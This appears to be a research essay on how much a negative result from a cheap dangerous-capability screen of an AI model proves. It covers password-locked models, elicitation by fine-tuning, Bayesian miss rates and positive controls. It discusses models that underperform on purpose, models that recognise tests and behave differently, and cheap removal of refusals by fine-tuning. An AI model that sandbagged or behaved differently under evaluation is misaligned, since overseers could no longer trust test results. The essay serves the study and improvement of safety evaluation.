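| Task | Problems | Locked model built from | Weak model imitated | After fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
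|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek 7B (code version) | Pythia-1B | Close to the score with the password |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek 7B (mathematics version) | Pythia-1B | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek 7B (code version) | Pythia-1B | Fast improvement, but a large gap remained |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Most of the hidden performance, after a few hundred examples |

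On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took far more demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model little to learn from. The remaining gap on explaining mistakes probably came from the demonstrations, because it nearly closed when the researchers used examples from their strongest model instead.

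Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one area usually restored performance in the other areas too, even in models with a different password for each area. The results were less consistent on MMLU.

Expert demonstrations are expensive, but according to these findings a developer may need only a handful, and they don't have to cover every kind of task. This weakens the case for leaving fine-tuning out of a screen to save money.

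Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their own hidden ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that the Llama-7B result weakens the conclusions from such a test. The problem will get worse if models become more capable than the people who write the demonstrations.

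Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on both coding tasks when the model's visible performance was good enough for training to build on. It did much worse on mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never produced a correct solution to reward. A screen that uses reinforcement learning can therefore miss hidden capabilities in the models that look weakest.

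These results may not fully carry over to an ordinary screen. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour in deliberately, so it was probably easy to bring out. They warn that fine-tuning may need many more examples when the model can't produce good answers as readily, which makes their results less informative about accidental under-elicitation than about deliberate hiding. They also trained a small toy model to be locked from the start, instead of adding the lock afterwards. Unlocking it took two to four times as much data, though still not much.

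### The Elicitation Game and what followed

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their password locks resist prompting, so the locks were a poor test of it. Hofstätter and colleagues set a harder test in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They used both ordinary password-locked models and more robust ones made with circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to show behaviour the trainers want to suppress.

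They compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering, which alters the signals passing through a model as it runs without changing its weights. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability but steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it from the more robust models.

The dangerous work a screen is meant to detect, such as writing an attack, is much more like the coding task than like answering multiple-choice questions. A developer who checked its prompts on multiple-choice questions could easily be misled into concluding that prompting was enough.

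Later results conflict with the earlier conclusion about steering. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a steering method that did as well as fine-tuning on multiple-choice reasoning in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The method also recovered locked coding ability in three models specialised for code. It takes little more compute than running the model, which would suit a cheap screen, but the tester needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely get.

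*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reuses both kinds of model from *The Elicitation Game* and describes another method that targets selected internal components. It still calls supervised fine-tuning a strong approach and the most widely adopted one. For now, fine-tuning looks like the safest choice for a screen, partly because it has worked in several independent experiments and partly because attackers can use it too.

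These locked models all stand in for a model that underperforms on purpose, and a real one might be harder to unlock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* cautions that its good results with training may not extend to models that underperform because of goals they developed themselves or reasoning they do during the test. Its underperforming models all came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Redwood Research considers existing tests for covert capabilities weak because models probably recognise tests, may be under-elicited and could be holding back. Apollo Research (2026) also cites models recognising tests as a reason to give outside evaluators deeper access.

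### Fine-tuning before release

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is a rare public example of a developer attacking its own model this way before release. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train it much further. They gave one copy extra training in biology, with a web browser, and another in hacking, with a command line. They trained the hacking copy on easier puzzles and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They also blocked websites that contained the answers.

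Biology scores rose substantially on several tests, mostly because the model no longer refused and could use a browser. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols after training aimed at that skill. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's in-house biology tests, by one point.

On the hacking tasks, scores barely changed. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. On the simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning and choosing the best of several actions at each step, but neither added more than four percentage points.

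OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. The card also reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned those other models, so they were probably more capable than their scores suggested, which supports the claim that gpt-oss added little.

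This is much better evidence than a low score from the release version. But it depends on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI cleared while describing its models as "on the cusp" of High in biology. The researchers also acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their scaffolds were simple, so a determined attacker might do better.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One was to report refusal rates before and after the training, and to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI responded by publishing several results for a version with only its refusals removed, so readers can see what the further training added. METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had written thresholds for biology in advance but wouldn't share them, so outsiders can't check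 how close the fine-tuned model came.

OpenAI restricted METR's review to changes feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

Few developers seem to test versions of their models fine-tuned for particular tasks. The LessWrong post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* found that only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and that there was limited evidence that it was keeping the commitment.

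### Who can fine-tune the model

Whether a screen needs fine-tuning depends a lot on what attackers will be able to do with the model after release.

| Access after release | What an attacker can change | What the screen should include |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Everything, including refusals | A version that doesn't refuse, and fine-tuning on the dangerous kind of work |
| A fine-tuning service | The model's behaviour, within the limits of the service | The same, with as much training as the service allows |
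| Chat or a programming interface only | Prompts, tools and scaffolds | A version that doesn't refuse, and light fine-tuning in place of good prompts that the testers may have missed |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models largely lack the safeguards a developer can apply when it runs a model itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers cheaply removed safety training from several open models. The developer can't take the weights back after release, so it can't undo a mistake in the screen.

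A fine-tuning service lets customers train a closed model on their own data without seeing its weights. The developer can inspect the data and close accounts, but the MAIAM review includes a case in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's refusals. Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restrictions on the data, although Google's published tests for dangerous capabilities covered only versions with safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for outside evaluators when customers will have it too.

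When a model is available only through chat, attackers can't train it, so heavy fine-tuning may overstate what they could achieve. Light fine-tuning is still worthwhile, because training on a few demonstrations is a quick way to approximate the best prompt that users will eventually find. The weights could also be stolen, which would let attackers fine-tune the model themselves.

A negative result from a chat-only screen should be applied only to chat-only access. If the developer later opens a fine-tuning service or releases the weights, the model needs a new test. The European code of practice already calls for testing that matches realistic attackers, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the code gives fine-tuning as one example of how to do this.

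### Teaching or revealing

Suppose fine-tuning lets the model in the hypothetical screen solve 35 tasks instead of 18. The developer could object that the training created the new ability, as a chemistry course does for a student, and that the original model can solve only 18.

Prompts can raise the same problem. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. Asking for a translation in the manner of a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't. Similarly, when Saebo and colleagues gave one model a demonstration that was already a nearly finished attack, its successes on hacking tasks rose from 15 of 27 to 26.

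The amount of training data is a good first check on whether fine-tuning taught a model an ability or revealed one it already had. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so if its programming scores jump after training on one, the ability was already there. A few hundred exam answers can't supply the facts needed for thousands of other questions either. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on the weak model's own answers slightly improved performance on two of their four tasks. They treat this as a side effect of how they locked the models, but those answers can hardly have taught the models to do better than the weak model. The developer's objection that fine-tuning taught the ability is much more plausible when the training data includes tens of thousands of expert examples.

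Testing on tasks unlike the training examples also helps. If the model improves only on puzzles that resemble those it trained on, it has probably learned a narrow trick. Improvement on other tasks rules that out, but it doesn't prove that the ability was latent, since training can also teach skills that carry over to new problems. The developer could give the same training to a weaker model that lacks the skill. If that model catches up, the training probably taught the skill.

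For a safety decision, though, it often doesn't matter whether training creates a capability or reveals it, if an attacker could realistically get the weights, data and computing power and do the training. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have, so their results probably overstate what a novice could achieve alone.

But a novice may not have to retrain the model themselves. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model left out better-resourced groups, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. A novice could download those weights. Open models with their refusals removed already circulate this way.

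The risk also depends on what the attacker could do without the model. Someone who can write thousands of expert demonstrations in biology already has most of the knowledge and may gain little from a model that imitates it. Someone with comparable expertise in hacking could gain a great deal, because many copies of a trained model can run at once.

If the invented model completes 35 tasks after 20 demonstrations, the screen's score of 18 was too low for any kind of access. If it needs 20,000 demonstrations, the developer could reasonably clear the model for chat, but shouldn't use the score of 18 to justify releasing the weights.

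## How much a negative result proves

Short token budgets, single attempts, poor scaffolds and refusals all lower a screen's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models that it catches. But a developer whose model gets a low score wants to know how likely the model is to be dangerous despite that score. This also depends on the screen's specificity and on the prior, the probability assigned to the model being dangerous before the screen was run.

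### From a low score to a probability

In the invented example, 20 of the 100 models were dangerous, so each model's prior probability of being dangerous was 20%. The screen missed six of the 20 and correctly passed 72 of the other 80. Six of the 78 models with low scores were therefore dangerous, so a low score reduces the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 7.7%.

The same reasoning works for any screen. Dangerous models that score low make up prior × (1 − sensitivity) of all models, and harmless models that score low make up (1 − prior) × specificity. The probability of danger after a low score is the dangerous part divided by the total:

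P(dangerous after a low score) = prior × (1 − sensitivity) / [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × specificity]

With a specificity of 95%, the formula gives these results:

| Sensitivity of the screen | Risk left, 1% prior | Risk left, 10% prior | Risk left, 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 34.5% |
| 70% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 24.0% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

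Suppose the developer wants the remaining risk to be below 1%. With a 10% prior, the screen needs a sensitivity of 91.4%. With a 50% prior, it needs 99.0%, so it can miss only about one dangerous model in 100. If the prior is below 1%, the developer meets the target without running the screen.

*Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, makes the same point about positive results. Its example is a hypothetical detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, used where few essays are AI-written. A flagged essay has only about a 16% chance of being AI-written, which implies that 1% of all the essays are. At that rate, an unflagged essay has a 0.05% chance of being AI-written. If half the class used AI, that chance would be 5%.

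So the same screen can be adequate for a model far below the danger level and inadequate for a model near it. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, similarly treats tests of dangerous capabilities as conservative evidence only when the developer can show a large margin of safety, because later improvements such as better scaffolds could make a model more dangerous. It expects arguments based on such tests to weaken as models improve, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

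Nobody can measure the prior for a new model, so a developer has to judge it from how close earlier models came to the threshold and how much has changed since. After OpenAI said in April 2025 that it expected to cross its High threshold in biology soon, a prior of 10% for its next major model would have been hard to defend.

The prior can also rise between tests. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro extends a negative result to models developed before the next regular round of testing. The reviewers were assessing a separate DeepMind safety case, the argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They objected that some of the abilities a model would need to do this also make it a better product, so the developer is working to add them.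 They wanted the safety case to specify which observations would invalidate it.

### Why models just over the threshold are easy to miss

The table treats sensitivity as a single number, but a screen usually catches a model far above the danger level more easily than one just above it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a theoretical model that shows this clearly. It assumes:

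- All dangers lie on one ordered scale, so each AI system has a true level of danger.
- Tests at each level y have a known sensitivity r(y), the rate at which they detect danger at that level.
- The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects.
- There are no false positives, because a test for a level above the system's true level always fails.

If the danger threshold is y* and the system's true level is y, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is:

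P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

When r is constant, this is exp(−r × (y − y*)), which depends only on the detection rate and how far the system is past the threshold. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and r is 0.5. A system escapes detection 78% of the time at level 5.5, 61% at level 6 and 8% at level 10. So as models approach and just pass the danger level, the prior is rising while the screen is at its least sensitive.

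Bova and colleagues also considered what happens if evaluators have few good tests for the more severe dangers. In their weaker scenario, with the threshold at 5 and consistent testing across the scale, the chance of missing the crossing altogether was just under 0.1. It rose to 0.4 when the detection rate dropped to 0.1 above level 6. When they set the threshold above the level where testing dropped off, the chance exceeded 0.8. They expect competition to cause this kind of drop, because companies rushing to release invest less in new tests.

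These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, since real tests give false positives and evaluators combine several kinds of test. They also found it hard to work out detection rates from published evaluations. Another weakness is that their derivation assumes failure on the harder tests gives no information about results on the easier ones. If all the tests run in the same broken scaffold, they will fail together.

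### When a failure is good evidence of inability

The probability that a model is dangerous despite a negative result depends on the test's specificity as well as its sensitivity, though specificity often makes little difference. With a 10% prior and 50% sensitivity, lowering specificity from 95% to 80% raises that probability only from 5.5% to 6.5%. Specificity matters much more when most harmless models would also test positive.

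Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July, makes this the basis of a general argument. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. Kaur argues that a procedure's success rate against dangerous models doesn't determine how much its failures prove. What counts is the gap between that rate and its success rate against acceptable models. After n independent trials that all fail to bring out the harm, the odds that the model is dangerous change by this factor:

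Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Here q₁ is the chance that one trial succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ is the same chance for an acceptable model. For a single run of a screen, q₁ is the sensitivity and 1 − q₀ is the specificity, so this is the same calculation as before, written in odds.

Kaur measures the evidence in bits, and each bit halves the odds of danger. Two rows of her table compare procedures with the same success rate against dangerous models. The last column applies her formula to a model with a 50% prior probability of being dangerous.

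| Five independent campaigns, all unsuccessful | q₁ | q₀ | Evidence | Risk left, 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating procedure | 0.90 | 0.10 | 15.85 bits | 0.002% |
| Non-discriminating procedure | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2.92 bits | 11.6% |

Kaur chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them on any real procedure, but the comparison still explains why a negative result can be weak evidence about which kind of model the tester has. If 85% of acceptable models also test positive, a negative result is unusual for any model and probably comes from bad luck or a technical fault.

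This also limits how far a developer can improve a screen by making it easier to pass. Supplying partial solutions, or counting any success in 1,000 attempts, will raise q₁, but if these changes raise q₀ nearly as much, a low score may be weaker evidence than before. Giving the model better tools and more tokens is safer, provided the tasks remain too hard for a model without the dangerous ability.

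A trial in these campaigns is one complete attempt by a tester. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial. Kaur thinks the most likely way to misuse her formula in the evaluator's favour is to count each message as a separate trial.

A clean result on a fixed list of prompts is much weaker evidence when the harm is rare. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one does so once in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts provides only 0.38 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. Matching the evidence from one unsuccessful campaign by the discriminating procedure would take roughly 4,400 prompts.

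Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts and an acceptable model does so once in 200, a clean result on 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single harmful answer would be. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* is more sceptical, because it treats a test result only as a lower bound on a model's abilities. The two views are compatible, since a series of failures can make an ability improbable without ruling it out.

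Kaur's favourable examples are about how often a model causes harm under a particular procedure. She says that a clean result is worth almost nothing, however many prompts it covers, when the question is whether any procedure could bring out a rare harm. The danger level in a safety policy is closer to this second question, since it depends on what a model can do under strong elicitation. A developer who wants to apply the formula to that danger level needs a realistic estimate of q₁, one that accounts for cases in which the screen's elicitation is too weak.

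Estimates like that are rare. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case asked whether its test results were more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it, and they gave qualitative ratings instead of numbers. The two people who did the work found that it made them examine the evidence carefully, but that the outputs weren't directly useful.

### Faults shared by every attempt

Kaur's formula raises the factor to the power n because it assumes that the trials are independent. Five campaigns that each had a 90% chance of success would all miss a dangerous model only once in 100,000 times. But if they all use a scaffold that can't read the model's commands, they will all fail, however many are run.

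Suppose there is a 10% chance that a scaffold doesn't work with a given dangerous model. When it does work, each run of the screen has a 50% chance of catching the model. With s for the chance of the shared fault, q for the success rate without it, and k for the number of runs, the chance of missing the model is:

P(all k runs miss) = s + (1 − s) × (1 − q)ᵏ

An evaluator who didn't know about the fault would see an overall success rate of 45% per run and might calculate 0.55ᵏ instead.

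| Runs | Actual chance of a miss | Chance if the runs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10.0% | Practically zero |

After ten runs, the evaluator understates the chance of a miss by a factor of about 40. More runs can't lower that chance below 10%, so the test's sensitivity never exceeds 90%. If the prior probability that the model has the dangerous capability is 10% and the test's specificity is 95%, the probability stays above 1% even after a negative result.

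Even a small chance of a shared fault removes most of the evidence in Kaur's stronger example. If there is a 5% chance that something prevents all five campaigns from working on any model, their failure provides about 3.6 bits of evidence instead of 15.85. That is only slightly more than the 3.17 bits that one failed campaign would provide if there were no risk of such a fault.

A milder version of the problem occurs when attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, in which m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between them:

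effective number of attempts = actual number / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If the invented screen ran each of its 50 tasks ten times, it would have 500 runs. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, they would provide about as much information as 91 independent runs. If all 500 runs shared a scaffold that gave them a correlation of 0.1, they would provide only about as much as 10, and adding more runs could not raise that number above 10. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate.

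Published results often leave out what a reader would need to calculate how often users would receive harmful responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not say how many of those were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were harmful.

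Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also assume independent trials in their formal test for whether a capability is absent. One version of the test checks results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough, which takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. That would suit a cheap screen, but if a broken tool makes a capable model fail every trial, the results look the same as those of a model without the capability, and the test would stop early and wrongly conclude that the capability is absent.

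Repeating a test helps with a shared fault only if something relevant changes between attempts. Kaur suggests starting each campaign afresh with a different operator or random seed. But a new seed won't fix a faulty scaffold, so at least some repeats should use a different scaffold, preferably built by different people. Evaluators should also look for the fault directly, and the AI Security Institute's elicitation checklist includes finding and fixing egregious failures. Running the screen on a model that ought to pass can also expose the fault.

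### Measuring how often a screen misses

A positive control is a model already known to have the dangerous capability. The developer runs it through the screen to see whether it reaches the pass mark. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report how often their tests detect the capability in them. She argues that nobody can judge how much a negative result proves without that rate.

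A developer needs many controls to show that a screen is good, although one can be enough to reveal that it is broken. If the true miss rate is m, the chance that the screen catches all of n independent controls is (1 − m)ⁿ. A screen with a 10% miss rate would catch 28 out of 28 controls 5.2% of the time and 29 out of 29 controls 4.7% of the time. So the screen must catch all of 29 independent controls for the developer to say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. If it misses one, it must catch 45 others to support the same claim.

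The next table gives the highest plausible miss rate, at 95% confidence, after a screen has caught every control. It also gives the result of using that rate in the probability formula, assuming 95% specificity.

| Controls, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate | Risk left, 10% prior | Risk left, 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5.0% | 32% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.9% | 21% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
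| 59 | 5.0% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

For a model with a 10% prior, even 29 controls leave the risk slightly above 1%. For a model near the danger level, with a 50% prior, the developer would need around 300 controls to get the risk below 1%.

Nobody has 300 suitable models, and few developers are likely to have 29. A control must reach the danger level under strong elicitation, and OpenAI didn't designate its first Critical model in cybersecurity until September 2026. The controls must also be independent. Ten versions of one model share most of their training and are likely to fail for the same reasons, so they may provide little more evidence than one.

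Controls should also be close to the danger level, because that is where a screen is most likely to fail. The model that the invented developer missed solved 35 tasks under strong elicitation but 18 in the screen, a gap of 17. With the same gap, a stronger control that could solve 48 tasks would score 31, still above the pass mark of 25. The developer would conclude that the screen worked, but the screen would keep missing models like the one that solved 35.

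A test can pass its positive controls and still be too small to detect the effect it was designed to measure. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study on modelling emotional responses to sound, found no effect in individual people's physiological recordings, although its positive controls passed. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper recommends reporting that calculation beside the controls. For an AI screen, the equivalent calculation would give the probability of catching a model exactly at the danger level, given the number of tasks and attempts.

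Researchers can also make their own controls. With password-locked models, for example, a tester can run the screen without the password and then use the password to check the result. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used such models to test a team of evaluators who didn't know which ones were underperforming. In the first phase of the final game, the team had 160 person-hours to examine five models. It caught only one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

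The study produced only ten models for a single team of evaluators, which by its own account is too few to estimate detection rates. Locked models may also be unusually easy to unlock, which would make a screen look more sensitive than it is. These models mainly test whether prompts or training can bring out a hidden ability. Unlocking one with a single demonstration doesn't show whether the token budget is large enough for a 20-hour attack.

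Kaur adds that a control can overstate a screen's sensitivity if the new model recognises the test and behaves differently but the control does not.

A developer can also send a random sample of low-scoring models to the confirmatory test, which avoids the need for special models. This directly addresses the verification bias that Cronin and Vickers described in cancer screening, and it measures misses among the kinds of model that the developer actually screens. However, each sampled model needs a full expert study, and most of these studies will find nothing.

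In the example with 100 models, 78 scored low and six of those were dangerous. Suppose the developer sends a random 20 of the 78 to the security professionals. If they find one dangerous model, the developer estimates that there are about four among all the low scorers, which puts the screen's sensitivity at 78%. If they find two, the estimate is about eight, and the sensitivity is 64%. The true figure is 70%, so either estimate is useful. But there is a 16% chance that the sample contains no dangerous models, and the screen would then appear to have missed nothing.

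The sample has to be random. If the developer retests only the low scorers that look suspicious, it may well find a larger number of dangerous models, but it won't learn how many there are among the rest.

### When the expensive test misses too

All of these estimates depend on knowing which models are dangerous, but the confirmatory test can also elicit capabilities weakly. When that test studies people using a model, its result also depends on how well they use it.

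*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and the rest to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). The models included o3, which OpenAI had cleared in April 2025.

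In the group with AI, 5.2% of people (4 of 77) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) in the group without it. Taken alone, this looks like evidence that the models didn't help.

But participants' total use of the models over the eight weeks ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI before the trial, with examples that weren't specific to the study. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although the work included judging the health of cells by eye. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled to get correct answers about assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and materials.

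Hong and colleagues conclude that their study may underestimate what more skilled novices could achieve, and warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. But they also found that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. More use alone evidently wasn't enough, and using the models better may take skills that a four-hour course doesn't teach.

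Whether this counts as weak elicitation depends on the threat. If the concern is an untrained person working alone with a chatbot, poor prompting is part of what the trial should measure. An attacker who practises for months, or gets a ready-made tool from someone more skilled, could do better than the participants, so the trial provides much less evidence about that attacker.

The trial also had too few successes to reliably detect a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

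If a safety policy set the danger level at a doubling of the odds, the trial's sensitivity at that level would be 36%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a negative result would lower a 50% prior probability that a model is dangerous only to 40%. If a developer ran the trial only on models flagged by a screen with 91.4% sensitivity, the two stages together would catch about a third of the models at that level.

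Other results from the trial point towards some benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a small drop in success, no effect, and a benefit large enough to worry about.

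*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists underpowered designs among the reasons a trial can fail to detect a real effect, and recommends reporting the likely size of an effect with its uncertainty. It also sets a strict significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. This reduces the risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, but with the same number of participants it makes a real effect easier to miss, which is usually the worse mistake in a trial meant to detect danger.

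A weak confirmatory test also makes the screen appear to miss fewer dangerous models than it does. Suppose the developer sends all 100 models to security professionals who detect only half of the dangerous ones, regardless of how those models scored on the screen. They find seven of the 14 that the screen caught and three of the six that it missed. The screen's estimated sensitivity is still correct, at 70%, but the low scorers appear to include three dangerous models instead of six.

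The error is worse if both tests share a weakness. Suppose the professionals use the same scaffold as the screen, and find 12 of the 14 dangerous models that scored high but only one of the six that scored low. The screen appears to have caught 12 of 13 dangerous models, a sensitivity of 92%, when it actually caught 14 of 20, or 70%. The estimate is too high even though every low scorer was checked, because the professionals missed five of the six dangerous models that the screen missed.

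## How strong a screen must be before testing can stop

Few developers can measure their screen's miss rate well enough to know how far to trust a low score, but every developer has to stop testing at some point. Published proposals offer three rules for deciding when. Testers can try at least as hard as the strongest realistic attacker would. They can leave the screen weak and compensate by lowering the score a model must stay below to pass. Or they can keep improving the elicitation until further work adds little. A developer may need to use all three together, because matching an attacker also requires a margin.

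### Matching the strongest realistic attacker

Redwood Research uses the term "bounding adversary" for a tester who stands in for an attacker. The developer can't test the real person, such as a terrorist who might misuse the model, so it substitutes someone at least as dangerous. If the substitute fails to get a harmful result, the real attacker presumably would too. The developer then only has to compare the substitute's labour and skills with the attacker's, and nobody has to know the model's full ability.

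In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the likely lone attackers combined and are probably more skilled. They also keep up with new methods, because they can use any scaffold that outside researchers publish, just as the terrorists can.

Redwood doubts that a developer could produce a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community", whose methods may improve a lot after the test. It suggests dividing a deployment into short periods in which methods hardly change, and repeating the evaluation in each. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still respond to a bad result.

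By this standard the hypothetical screen is very weak. At roughly $10 for a run capped at 50 million tokens, one attempt with one million tokens costs about a dollar. A realistic attacker would not abandon a break-in after spending so little.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could defend a negative result on hacking. It starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into narrower claims that tests can support. One is that the model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests this with capture-the-flag tasks and must also defend a separate claim that its testers did not under-elicit the model.

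How much elicitation effort a screen needs depends on the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker. For a sophisticated one, testers need state-of-the-art elicitation, which means thorough prompting, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, refined repeatedly on practice tasks. Ideally, they continue until they know of no approach that would predictably bring a large gain. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public leaderboards for AI agents to see what works for other people.

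The developer then gives an independent reviewer the transcripts of individual runs and a write-up of the process. Under METR's elicitation guidelines, every failed run should come with an explanation of why the model failed. The reviewer could check that the cause was not a simple fault and that it met one of three conditions: it was new in the final test, the testers had already tried to fix it, or it remained after they had dealt with the five biggest causes. METR also says that the testers' choices about which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score, and it treats a significant drop as evidence of gaming.

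Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail, known as defeaters. People who discover better elicitation methods may keep them secret. A government may have better training data than the testers, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities. They suggest addressing both with a conservative capability threshold, so the developer still needs a margin after seriously trying to match the attacker.

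*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* adds that testers may need an advantage over attackers. Testers might have a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and that they can fine-tune, while the public gets only a restricted interface. If someone steals the weights, or the developer releases them, attackers have much the same access as testers. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a state, and they can't easily find out what a state can do because that information is secret.

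Testers can't use a human attacker as the standard to match when the worry is that the model will cause harm on its own, because there is no such attacker. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that testers would have to get close to the "true limit" of the model's abilities, and that it is unclear how anyone could currently justify claiming to have done so.

A safety case against scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals, faces the same difficulty. The developer must either elicit performance near the model's ceiling or reliably estimate that ceiling from the observed score, perhaps using a record of how much elicitation has improved past results. The developer must also show that the model isn't underperforming on purpose, and could argue that the model isn't able to, that monitoring would reveal it, or that training has removed the behaviour.

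### Lowering the pass mark instead

A developer that wants to keep its screen cheap can estimate how far the screen understates a model's ability, and allow for that:

pass mark = danger level − largest measured elicitation gap − growth expected before the next test

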